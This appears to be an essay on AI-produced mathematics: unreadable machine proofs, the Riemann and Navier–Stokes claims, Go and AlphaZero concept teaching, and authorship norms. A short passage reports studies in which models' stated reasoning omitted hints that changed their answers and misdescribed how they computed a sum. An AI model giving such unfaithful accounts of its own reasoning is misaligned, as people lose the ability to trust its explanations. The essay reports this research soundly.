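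The difference shows up even in simple mathematics. The first four odd numbers, 1, 3, 5 and 7, add up to 16, or 4², and the first n odd numbers always add up to n². One proof is to check that if the claim holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². This proves the claim, but the result may still look like a coincidence. Another proof starts with n² dots arranged in a square. The next larger square needs an extra row of n dots, an extra column of n dots and one dot for the corner, which add up to the next odd number, 2n + 1. The algebra is the same in both proofs, but the second gives most people the feeling of seeing why the claim is true.

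### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then checked, case by case, that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs a fifth colour, so no such map exists. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) notes that people devised the strategy and that the machine's part was tedious rather than deep.

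A few years later, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether this was a proof at all. Mathematicians had expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read through them and grasp them as a whole, but nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this one. Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem meant relying on evidence that the machine and its program worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. If so, either the theorem had no proof in the traditional sense or the meaning of "proof" had changed.

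One reply is that mathematicians already trusted colleagues' long proofs without reading them. Proof assistants have since weakened Tymoczko's worry about reliability, because several independent programs can now check every step. But they don't make a proof surveyable. At a congress in 1978, Haken said the computer could print the full sequence of logical steps on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" He distinguished that sequence from the demonstration that people read.

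In a 1994 essay, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". By that measure, a proof that nobody understands can achieve little even if it answers a question.

### From first proof to textbook

Thurston's remark reappears in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao starts with a simple goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and revises it as he finds ways it could go wrong.

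People who pursue only that goal will produce many wrong proofs, so someone has to verify them. A verified proof may still be one that nobody can explain, so it also needs a clear exposition. Even a clear paper achieves little if other mathematicians ignore it, which is why Tao adds a stage in which referees and readers examine the result, accept it and start using it. In the last stage, which he calls canonicalisation, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, connect it to related results, find "its right proof rather than its first proof" and teach it to students. Tao thinks this stage is the slowest and most valuable. He calls the work of refereeing, explaining, publishing and simplifying a proof "digestion".

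For a long time nobody needed to spell these stages out. A person who solved a hard problem had usually understood the solution, and often invented a technique that others could learn, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of progress. Tao expects AI to change that, because companies can now aim for solved problems directly. He cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

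The early stages are already speeding up faster than the later ones. Cosme Llópez (2026), in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents*, reports that agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. He also cites figures showing that the share of new mathematics preprints whose authors disclosed a substantive contribution from AI rose from 1.4% in March 2026 to 14.1% by 20 August. Tao writes that the Erdős problems website had collected dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check the argument, and some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to.

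### Why these proofs are hard to read

Tao finds the spelling and grammar of AI-written proofs almost flawless, but he complains that they often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the new idea, or even obscure it. They also tend to leave out how the result relates to earlier work and an overview that would help readers decide whether to continue. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Maksym Radziwiłł called OpenAI's papers on the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis horribly written and said any journal would reject them at once.

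Better writing would help, but Tao warns that a proof can also be too polished. When a person has struggled with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Readers can take this "natural friction" as a sign to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers, filling the margins with frustrated notes, and he says this is how he learned the way Bourgain thought. In an AI-written proof, the hard steps can look as easy as the routine ones, and readers usually can't ask which approaches failed first.

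Gamburd blames unreadable proofs on training, because rewarding a system whenever a proof checker accepts its work does not favour readable proofs over unreadable ones. This seems right for a reward based only on the checker, though developers could also reward short or well-organised proofs.

Most of the evidence about style consists of remarks like these. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure style in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They had three language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, Claude Opus 4.6 three times and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and everything it was allowed to cite, namely Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and the earlier propositions. It received no human proof and had to list everything it used.

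The researchers compared these lists with the citations in Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid. If A and B are two lists, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = (number of items in both) / (number of items in at least one).

Identical lists have a similarity of 1. If Heath cites two propositions and a model cites the same two plus three definitions, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4.

Two Opus proofs of the same proposition had an average similarity of about 0.68, compared with about 0.37 for an Opus proof and Heath's. The models' proofs tended to work from first principles where Heath cites a later theorem, a style Li and colleagues call "building from the ground up". Around 40% of the models' citations went to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Heath's. Heath's proofs contain 1,889 citations in total, while Opus made about 3,575 per run and the two newer models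 made more than 4,900 each. The AI proofs were also longer, averaging 568 words for Opus, 702 for Fable and 375 for GPT-6 Astra, against 314 for Heath.

Despite those numbers, most of the proofs resembled Heath's. In the final Opus results, about 68% followed the same logical path as Heath's in finer or coarser steps, and another 5% cited exactly the same items. The remaining 27% took a different route. That share was much higher for harder propositions, rising from 10% where Heath's proof was shortest to 69% where it was longest. Only 7% of Fable's proofs took a different route, compared with 35% of GPT-6 Astra's.

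Part of the gap may arise because Heath leaves some basic assumptions unstated, while the models had instructions to list everything. As in the example with three extra definitions, this lowers the similarity even when the reasoning is the same. "Human style" here also means the style of one book. Euclid was probably in the models' training data, but that should have made their proofs more like Heath's, so it can't explain the difference. The results fit Tao's complaint about trivial detail quite well, but they don't show whether people find the AI proofs harder to understand or whether the pattern holds for research mathematics.

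### A counterexample that anyone can check

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that he found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) credits the model alone.

The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps that move points around according to polynomials. One example sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). To see what a map does near a point, one takes the derivative of each output with respect to each input and arranges the results in a square grid, which here is

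```
1   2y
0   1
```

The determinant of the grid is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1. A map can be undone near any point where its determinant is nonzero. Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can always be undone everywhere by another polynomial map. The map in this example can be undone by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y).

Two calculations are enough to confirm a counterexample. The first is to compute the determinant, which takes nine derivatives in three dimensions, and check that every term containing a variable cancels, leaving a nonzero number. The second is to put two different points into the map and get the same output. The map then has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two places. The counterexample is therefore a certificate, like the factors of 8051. It disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions,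 since any further coordinates can be left unchanged.

Weinreich agrees that the counterexample is easy to check by hand, but says it is much harder to see where it came from. Tao wrote a "digestion" of the counterexample on his blog. According to Superinteressante, he used a chatbot to discuss the problem and check some of the calculations. His post gave other mathematicians an explanation they could read and argue with, though it could not make the result more certain.

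Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, objects that this explanation was itself a report of what an AI system had told Tao. He compares it to an old chess trick in which a beginner plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. This guarantees one win or two draws, but nobody would credit the beginner with the win.

The comparison fits someone who just forwards what a chatbot writes. It fits less well if the person can later answer questions or use the idea without help, since students also get most of their mathematics from someone else. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales first asks an AI system for the new ideas and the general picture, then tries to fill in the details himself, which the beginner in Weinreich's story never has to do. Weinreich's stronger point is that writing out an argument gives a deeper understanding than reading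 one, as many mathematicians would recognise from experience.

### Forty-nine pages and half a page

OpenAI's October paper claiming to prove the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis was 49 pages long. A few weeks later, Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page, Superinteressante reports. A summary for specialists can cite known theorems and omit routine estimates, so half a page is unlikely to be a complete proof for anyone else. But if he is right, the new idea was small and hard to find in the original paper.

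Other people have also reworked the argument. According to *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026), one Lean user independently formalised the version stating that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 11/12, and Alex Kontorovich wrote a direct Lean proof of the same fact. Two other people formalised refinements of the stronger version, which replaces 11/12 with 7/8.

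The paper presenting Claude's August result about the zeta function was also hard to read. The result raised the proven share of nontrivial zeros with real part exactly 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Fakti.bg's *Mathematician claims AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis*. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave up on the paper after two hours. He told Live Science that there was something in it, but it was too complicated and not human.

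### The Navier–Stokes manuscript

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement came with a 166-page manuscript and 616,000 lines of Lean. Gamburd noted soon afterwards that nobody had publicly claimed to have read all of it. Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol published a first reading later that month. Anders Hansen's team found that the Lean code follows a different argument from the manuscript, so even a full reading of the manuscript might not explain the formal proof.

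Gamburd contrasts the manuscript with Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's proof in August that a fluid without viscosity can break down. They also used AI and Lean, but Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in half an hour by phone, which Tao called "a refreshing change" from communicating through AI. The contrast suggests that a proof developed with AI need not be obscure if someone follows the argument closely enough as it develops to explain it to a colleague.

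Gamburd quotes a test that Timothy Gowers has proposed for results like this, based on how the best human methods are surprising at first but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". People can apply the test only after taking considerable time to absorb a method, so an early verdict on the Navier–Stokes method would mean little. Gamburd thinks people can presumably read the manuscript. He is more worried about future proofs too long and tangled for anyone to follow in a lifetime.

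### The Riemann proof becomes shorter

When Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he wrote that it would probably be "massively simplified, likely immediately" (quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Five days later, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, 99.6% fewer than the original. Rubinstein checked it with Lean's kernel and five other kernels, which accepted it after five hours.

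Reading the short version at one line per second would take under three eight-hour days instead of about 600, but that wouldn't amount to understanding it. A very compact formal proof can be hard to follow for the same reason as a very compact program. Sernau also released a "readable" edition, which has 300,000 lines, about four times as many as the short version.

### The argument in outline

The proof turns a claim about zeros into a claim about primes, then proves that second claim by comparing how divisible certain objects are with how large they can be.

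Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, explains the first part in a six-page note of 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. Her "fourth-power criterion", as described by MeteoWeb (2026), uses a sum based on the von Mangoldt function, which picks out powers of primes and was also used in the primitive-sets proof. The sum records the contribution of inert primes, which do not factorise in a certain larger number system. Among the numbers a + bi, for example, 3 and 7 are inert, but 5 is not, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i).

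Holtz looks at this sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, and gives the value at j⁴ a weight of 4j³. That weight is roughly the distance from j⁴ to the next fourth power, so each sample stands in for the stretch of numbers after it. She proves that the Riemann hypothesis follows if, for every positive ε, the resulting average grows no faster than

T^(2+ε).

If j runs up to T, the numbers involved go up to T⁴. The exponent is 1/2 because T² is the square root of T⁴.

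Any nontrivial zeros off the line with real part 1/2 come in pairs, one on each side, so one of them has a real part greater than 1/2. The criterion works because such a zero would make the sum swing above the limit, and these swings would be visible even at fourth powers alone. It is therefore enough to prove an upper limit, without a lower one.

It remains to show that the sum really does stay under the limit. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* says that Rubinstein has explained the underlying argument in 15 steps, and that one central idea is a conflict between divisibility and size. The principle is easy to see with whole numbers. If a positive whole number N is divisible by 2³, 3² and 5, it must be at least 360, and therefore

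3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 ≤ log N.

An upper limit on N therefore gives an upper limit on a weighted sum of logarithms of primes, the kind of sum Holtz's criterion requires. The objects in the actual proof are much more complicated than whole numbers. They come from theta functions and from elliptic curves with complex multiplication, which are curves with unusually many symmetries.

The objects have to be divisible many times over, or the limit will be too weak. Stepanov's older argument gets this divisibility from repeated roots. Here the chain of theta lifts replaces them, with each lift imitating one repetition. Claude suggested a length of √X, where X is how far the sum over prime powers runs. Alpöge's timeline, as IBTimes UK describes it, fits this outline because it lists determinants, theta lifts and divisibility calculations.

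The second part relies on a great deal of mathematics. Tao said the proof appears to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures that connects distant areas of mathematics. Filippo Nuccio said it seems to contain practically all the number theory of the past 50 years.

### What the explanations leave out

Several texts give more than an outline, but none is yet a complete proof that people have written and checked in ordinary mathematical language.

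| Version | Length | What supports the hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Sernau and colleagues | 76,000 or 300,000 lines of Lean | A complete formal proof |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses that the guide leaves unproved |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's exposition | 1,155 pages | A full account written with AI, without complete independent review |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | A full account written with AI, without complete independent review |
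| Holtz's note | 6 pages | The Lean proof |

Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and aimed for the style of classical number theory. The first version, of 164 pages, appeared the day after Alpöge's announcement, and the second a day later. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and a main inequality, which gives an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It proves the two estimates from published theorems for suitably chosen primes. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms, which it leaves unproved. A specialist can still compare any one of them with the part of the Lean code that is supposed to establish it. Rubinstein also works through the simplest case in full, which involves the lemniscate, a curve shaped like a figure of eight.

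A team at the University of Zagreb under Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform, Aleph, to turn the proof into an article within days. Slijepčević told srednja.hr in *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that the article was apparently the first full version in ordinary language, and that giving the proof a more understandable logical structure mattered more than translating it. Saha had expected mathematicians to shorten the proof to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000. The long expositions, written with heavy use of AI, got it below 10,000 within about ten days.

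Holtz's note, which ChatGPT helped her write, is only six pages long because it takes the inequality about primes as given. It proves that the inequality implies the hypothesis, and does not condense the 17 million lines. MeteoWeb's account of the note is detailed, but it also reports Alpöge's joke about a 250,000-page draft as fact, so its finer points deserve some caution.

### Does understanding simply come later?

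Some mathematicians think it matters little that a correct proof comes before people understand it, because they will understand it in time. Fakti.bg quotes Tao as expecting that understanding the proof will take a while, "although in this case at least we have an author we can communicate with". Alpöge intends to explain the reasoning properly. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, said the proof could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results" once people understand it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

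A proof can also be useful before anyone understands it. Thousands of theorems that were proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis no longer need that assumption. In *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros*, Pintz (2026) already draws conclusions about a large class of functions related to zeta from the announced result, and to do so he needs to know only that it is true.

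Radziwiłł takes the opposite view. He said that the object of mathematics, like the rest of science, is "really the question 'why?'" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Conrad wasn't a neutral observer, because his former student was about to publish a rival attempt, but many others share the concern. Li and colleagues recall that in September, 25 Fields medallists signed a letter describing problem-solving as only a tool and proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight".

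The two sides could agree that understanding is valuable and still disagree about how reliably it follows from a verified proof. The progress on the Riemann proof in its first two weeks is encouraging but a poor guide to other results, because this was the most famous problem in mathematics and experts dropped other work to study it. Most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts will not get that much attention. Tao predicts that proofs will pile up at every stage after the first, and he doesn't believe human referees can be removed.

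Simplification can also stall, as it did with the four-colour theorem. In 1997, Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a new proof that reduced the number of arrangements to 633, but they still needed a computer to check them. Some theorems may have no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. If so, waiting longer or writing more clearly would not help.

People can show that they understand a method by applying it to a new problem. On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the Riemann argument to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. According to Root.cz, an independent check found that the code compiles and assumes three outside theorems, but someone still has to confirm that these assumptions match the published theorems. Even a correct extension would be ambiguous evidence of human understanding, because an AI system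 could adapt the formal proof to a new setting without any person learning why it works.

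## Teaching people concepts found inside stronger systems

The Riemann proof is written out, so anyone who doubts a step can look for the lines that establish it, however hard the proof is to read. A program that plays a board game better than any person has no comparable text to check. Its skill lies in its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, and people normally see only its moves.

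### Move 37

The most famous of these moves comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players traditionally avoided this because it lets the opponent build territory along the fourth line. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game.

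AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. It could still choose the move because a network trained on human games only suggested candidates, which a search then tested. Bailey explains in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the network's suggestion counts for less the more often the search tries a move, so good results can outweigh a low initial estimate.

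AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) shows that KataGo, a later open-source program that also plays better than any person, would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same move as AlphaGo. This is good evidence that the move was strong, although KataGo works in a similar way and might misjudge the move in the same way. The match between the two programs doesn't give players a reason for the move that they could use in another game.

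### How professional play changed

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after either move. The quality score, in percentage points, is

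100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the player scores 97.

To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move at which a game departed from every earlier game in the database and subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that departs at move 10 scores 50. Scores naturally fall over the years as players try more sequences.

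The quality of play changed fairly little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and then rose sharply, as did novelty. Before superhuman programs arrived, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, because new moves had improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. But each game has only one such new move, so other moves account for most of the total improvement. Shin and colleagues also do not determine whether the novelty caused the better play.

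### Did players just memorise the machines' moves?

Memorising the programs' openings does not seem to explain all of this improvement. The improvement remained when the researchers removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games no longer followed any previously played sequence by move 21. Players also replied better after an opponent departed from a memorised sequence, when having memorised it is of little use.

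The researchers tested whether copying explained the rise in novelty. They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database and dated them just before the programs arrived, so that any sequence people had copied from those games would no longer count as new. The rise hardly changed.

These tests are better at ruling out memorisation of whole games than of parts of games. A standard corner sequence, called a joseki, can appear in a new whole-board position. A player might also have copied KataGo's second choice, or another program's first. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation can't be the sole explanation.

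A 2026 match shows how useful it can be to memorise an AI's corner sequences. Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, an advantage of about 18 points. In *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that KataGo started a very complicated corner fight in the second game, which Shin Jinseo played perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers beforehand. However, Morse thinks that professional openings now depend less on exact sequences and more on principles. For example, players have learned from AI that they can break off any standard pattern when another part of the board matters more.

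Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals as replicating AI moves instead of developing their own style, and reports that Shin Jinseo matches the AI's choice over 37% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of copying, because the 2023 study found a 40% match in games that included decades of play from before AlphaGo, though it covered only the early part of each game.

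### Seeing moves and asking questions

The timing of the improvement suggests that players needed more than AlphaGo's moves. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, followed 357 Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. The players hardly improved in the year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee, but improved markedly after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero appeared. They could now enter any position and see the estimated chance of winning after each possible move, along with the program's predicted continuation. Professionals doing military service, who had no access to such programs, did not improve, which makes a general rise in standards a less likely explanation.

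Shin and colleagues say that players learned from the AI's "reasoning processes" rather than its actions. This description is generous, because players saw win rates and continuations, which show what would happen but give no reasons. Players could also analyze as many positions as they liked with Leela Zero, and the study can't separate the benefit of doing so from that of seeing evaluations.

The gains came in the first 50 moves, with no visible improvement in moves 51 to 140. Memorisation could explain this pattern, but so could general opening principles that are little help in a complicated fight.

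Longer-term evidence suggests that AI changed how people play Go but didn't transform it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) compared the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to normal. New families of openings did not appear on the scale seen in the early twentieth century. This is consistent with the 2023 study, because players can open in a familiar way and still play something new at move 10.

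In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in playing style that wouldn't show up in a list of moves. They used KataGo to estimate how strongly the fates of different groups of stones and disputed areas depend on each other. A position has high "tension" if one move could affect many of these groups and areas. Professionals now sustain more tension than they did before AlphaGo, and their play has become more like that of the engines. However, the rise in tension began after 2008, when much weaker programs were in use, so AlphaGo can't have started it.

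### A direction inside AlphaZero

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs' moves had in common. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched for ideas to teach people inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games.

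When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. One layer that the researchers studied produces 16,384 of them. The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the space of these activations, given by a list v with one number for each activation. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in v and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

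AlphaZero also searches ahead, and its search produces a preferred line of play and worse lines that it rejects. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a rejected one. The researchers looked for the v that minimises ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, while satisfying

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T,

where T is the length of the line. The concept must therefore be at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the rejected one. If the purpose of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality points the other way. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero, which removes irrelevant information. (A list of only zeros also satisfies the inequality as written, so a working version needs a further condition, such as a minimum gap.) The researchers added rejected lines that branch off later in the plan,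 which makes it less likely that v fits by accident.

Most of these directions are useless for teaching because they describe a familiar idea or fit only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether another network could learn the concept each one represents. For each concept, they collected positions in which the same direction separates the preferred line from the rejected one, and split them into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. A concept counted as teachable if training on its positions helped the student on the test set more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

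The last filter was for novelty. The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main patterns in the network's activations for each set. They tried to rebuild v from each set of patterns and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. "Novel" here means that the concept is represented better in AlphaZero's games than in human games, so a person may still have had the idea before.

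### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each received three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

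| Grandmaster | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the natural move is to develop a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first plays it two squares further, to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards.

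Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, because four people and about 100 answers are too few to support firm conclusions. Some of the later puzzles may have been easier. Seeing AlphaZero's strange solutions may also have taught the players to look for strange moves, though players at this level already do so routinely. The researchers guarded against this problem with the student networks by training some on random positions. The grandmasters had no such comparison group, so the study can't separate learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

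### Asking the model to explain itself

AlphaZero can't describe its concepts in words, and the researchers admit that they can't say exactly what unites the puzzles for the concept above. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that language models can now justify their moves in English and suggests that this could help people learn faster. That depends on whether the explanations are reliable, and Schut and colleagues used worked examples partly to avoid the risk of unreliable explanations.

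Two Anthropic papers from 2025 tested whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. In one, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

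Both papers tested models that are now old, so current models may do better or worse. The addition example also shows that a model's explanation can misdescribe how it got the answer and still teach a method that works, in this case carrying the one. Similarly, mathematicians can check an explanation of a proof without knowing how the model found the proof. FunSearch avoids any mismatch between explanation and method, because the short program that people read is the one that built the cap set. An explanation of a chess move is harder to check, because a player can only see whether it leads to good moves in other positions.

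### A concept or a move

*what was so great about move 37* sets a demanding standard for understanding that move. A player must recognise when a position calls for a similar move, find exactly where to play it, and explain why. A player who has only memorised move 37 can repeat it in the same position, but will rarely meet that position again.

Schut and colleagues tested whether players could recognise new cases, which is probably the most important part of learning a concept. A stricter test would include positions where the concept seems to apply but doesn't. In the bishop puzzle, a player who had learned the concept would check whether Black's pawn had moved before sacrificing the queen, while a player who had learned only the sacrifice would make it either way. Testing the players again months later would show whether they had retained the concept.

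Being able to put a concept into words matters less than being able to use it. The grandmasters solved new puzzles based on concepts that have no name, and a student who can repeat a proverb about good play may still choose the wrong move.

Morse also uses predictions as a test in his own study. He might guess that a different move will raise KataGo's score by half a point, then check. If the score falls by three points instead, he revises his theory and tries again. Someone who had only memorised KataGo's moves would have no theory to revise and no grounds for disagreeing with the program. According to Morse, Shin Jinseo has commented on his own championship games and pointed out moves where he believes KataGo's recommendation is a mistake.

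## Authorship, priority and prizes

Mathematicians expect one another to say whose ideas they use, and their jobs and prizes depend on the answer, but they have no settled way of doing this when an AI system is involved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits AI in its title and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in the line below. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the Navier–Stokes paper names OpenAI as its author but follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

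### Seven contributions

To produce a mathematical result, someone has to choose the problem, supply the approach, find the argument, check it, recognise why it matters, explain it and pay for the work. One or two authors traditionally did most of this while a university paid their salaries. With AI, a different person, company or program may do each part.

Choosing a problem can give away part of the answer. Weinreich describes how Ronnie Cheng finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and gave the same project to an AI system called Danus before releasing the paper. Danus found an equivalent proof without having seen Cheng's. But Cheng already knew the question had an answer within reach, which nobody knows about an open problem.

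The person who supplies an approach may play no part in the final proof, as with Córdoba and his colleagues. Recognising a result's importance can also be separate from proving it. OpenAI's model proved a bound on circuits in its November paper on matrix multiplication, but outside researchers drew attention to the bound.

People who check results usually get little credit, and their independence can be questionable. Weinreich objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded First Proof, which tests their models on research problems. The project's directors received no pay, but some of the money went to research grants for the referees.

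Mathematicians normally use a footnote to thank whoever funds their work. A footnote may be too little credit when a single attempt costs millions, as the Navier–Stokes run did, because the funder also decides which problems are attempted.

### Why journals do not accept AI authors

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, stated in 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. It also cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. (Patent law has its own test for who counts as an inventor.)

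Journals do not accept AI models as authors because authors must be accountable for their work. Even if a model found every idea in a paper, a journal could not hold it to account for an error discovered two years later. Its developer might have retired the model by then.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), describes the norm in mathematics that authors should understand a paper's argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. By this norm, neither a person nor a machine counts as the author of a proof that nobody understands.

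OpenAI put its own name on the Navier–Stokes paper. A company can take some responsibility for a paper, for example by withdrawing it, as OpenAI did with three of its October manuscripts. But it can't give a seminar and answer questions unless one of its employees understands the proof.

Weinreich proposes replacing authorship with "co-ownership". Any mathematician who showed an author's level of understanding could claim a share in a paper, even after publication, and journals would decide how to test that understanding. This would reward people who explain difficult proofs, but it would also give someone who studied a proof the same standing as someone who found it. Weinreich admits that explaining one paper in full can take an entire graduate course.

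Tao has suggested a smaller change, moving some of the prestige for finding a proof first to the people who verify and digest it. Weinreich replies that checking a flood of AI-written papers sounds boring, not prestigious. That might matter less if universities hired people for doing it. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change their incentives as the value of different kinds of work changes. It also recommends crediting participants in large collaborations. The report presents the conclusions of 32 mathematicians who met in October.

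### Grading an AI system's autonomy

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose grading AI-assisted results on two scales. The first measures autonomy: H for mainly human work, C for a collaboration in which people and AI both made essential contributions, and A for essentially autonomous work. The second measures significance, from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. Separate scales make it harder to pass off a minor result as a major one just because a machine found it alone. Feng and colleagues also suggest publishing each result with a card that records the important exchanges between people and the model.

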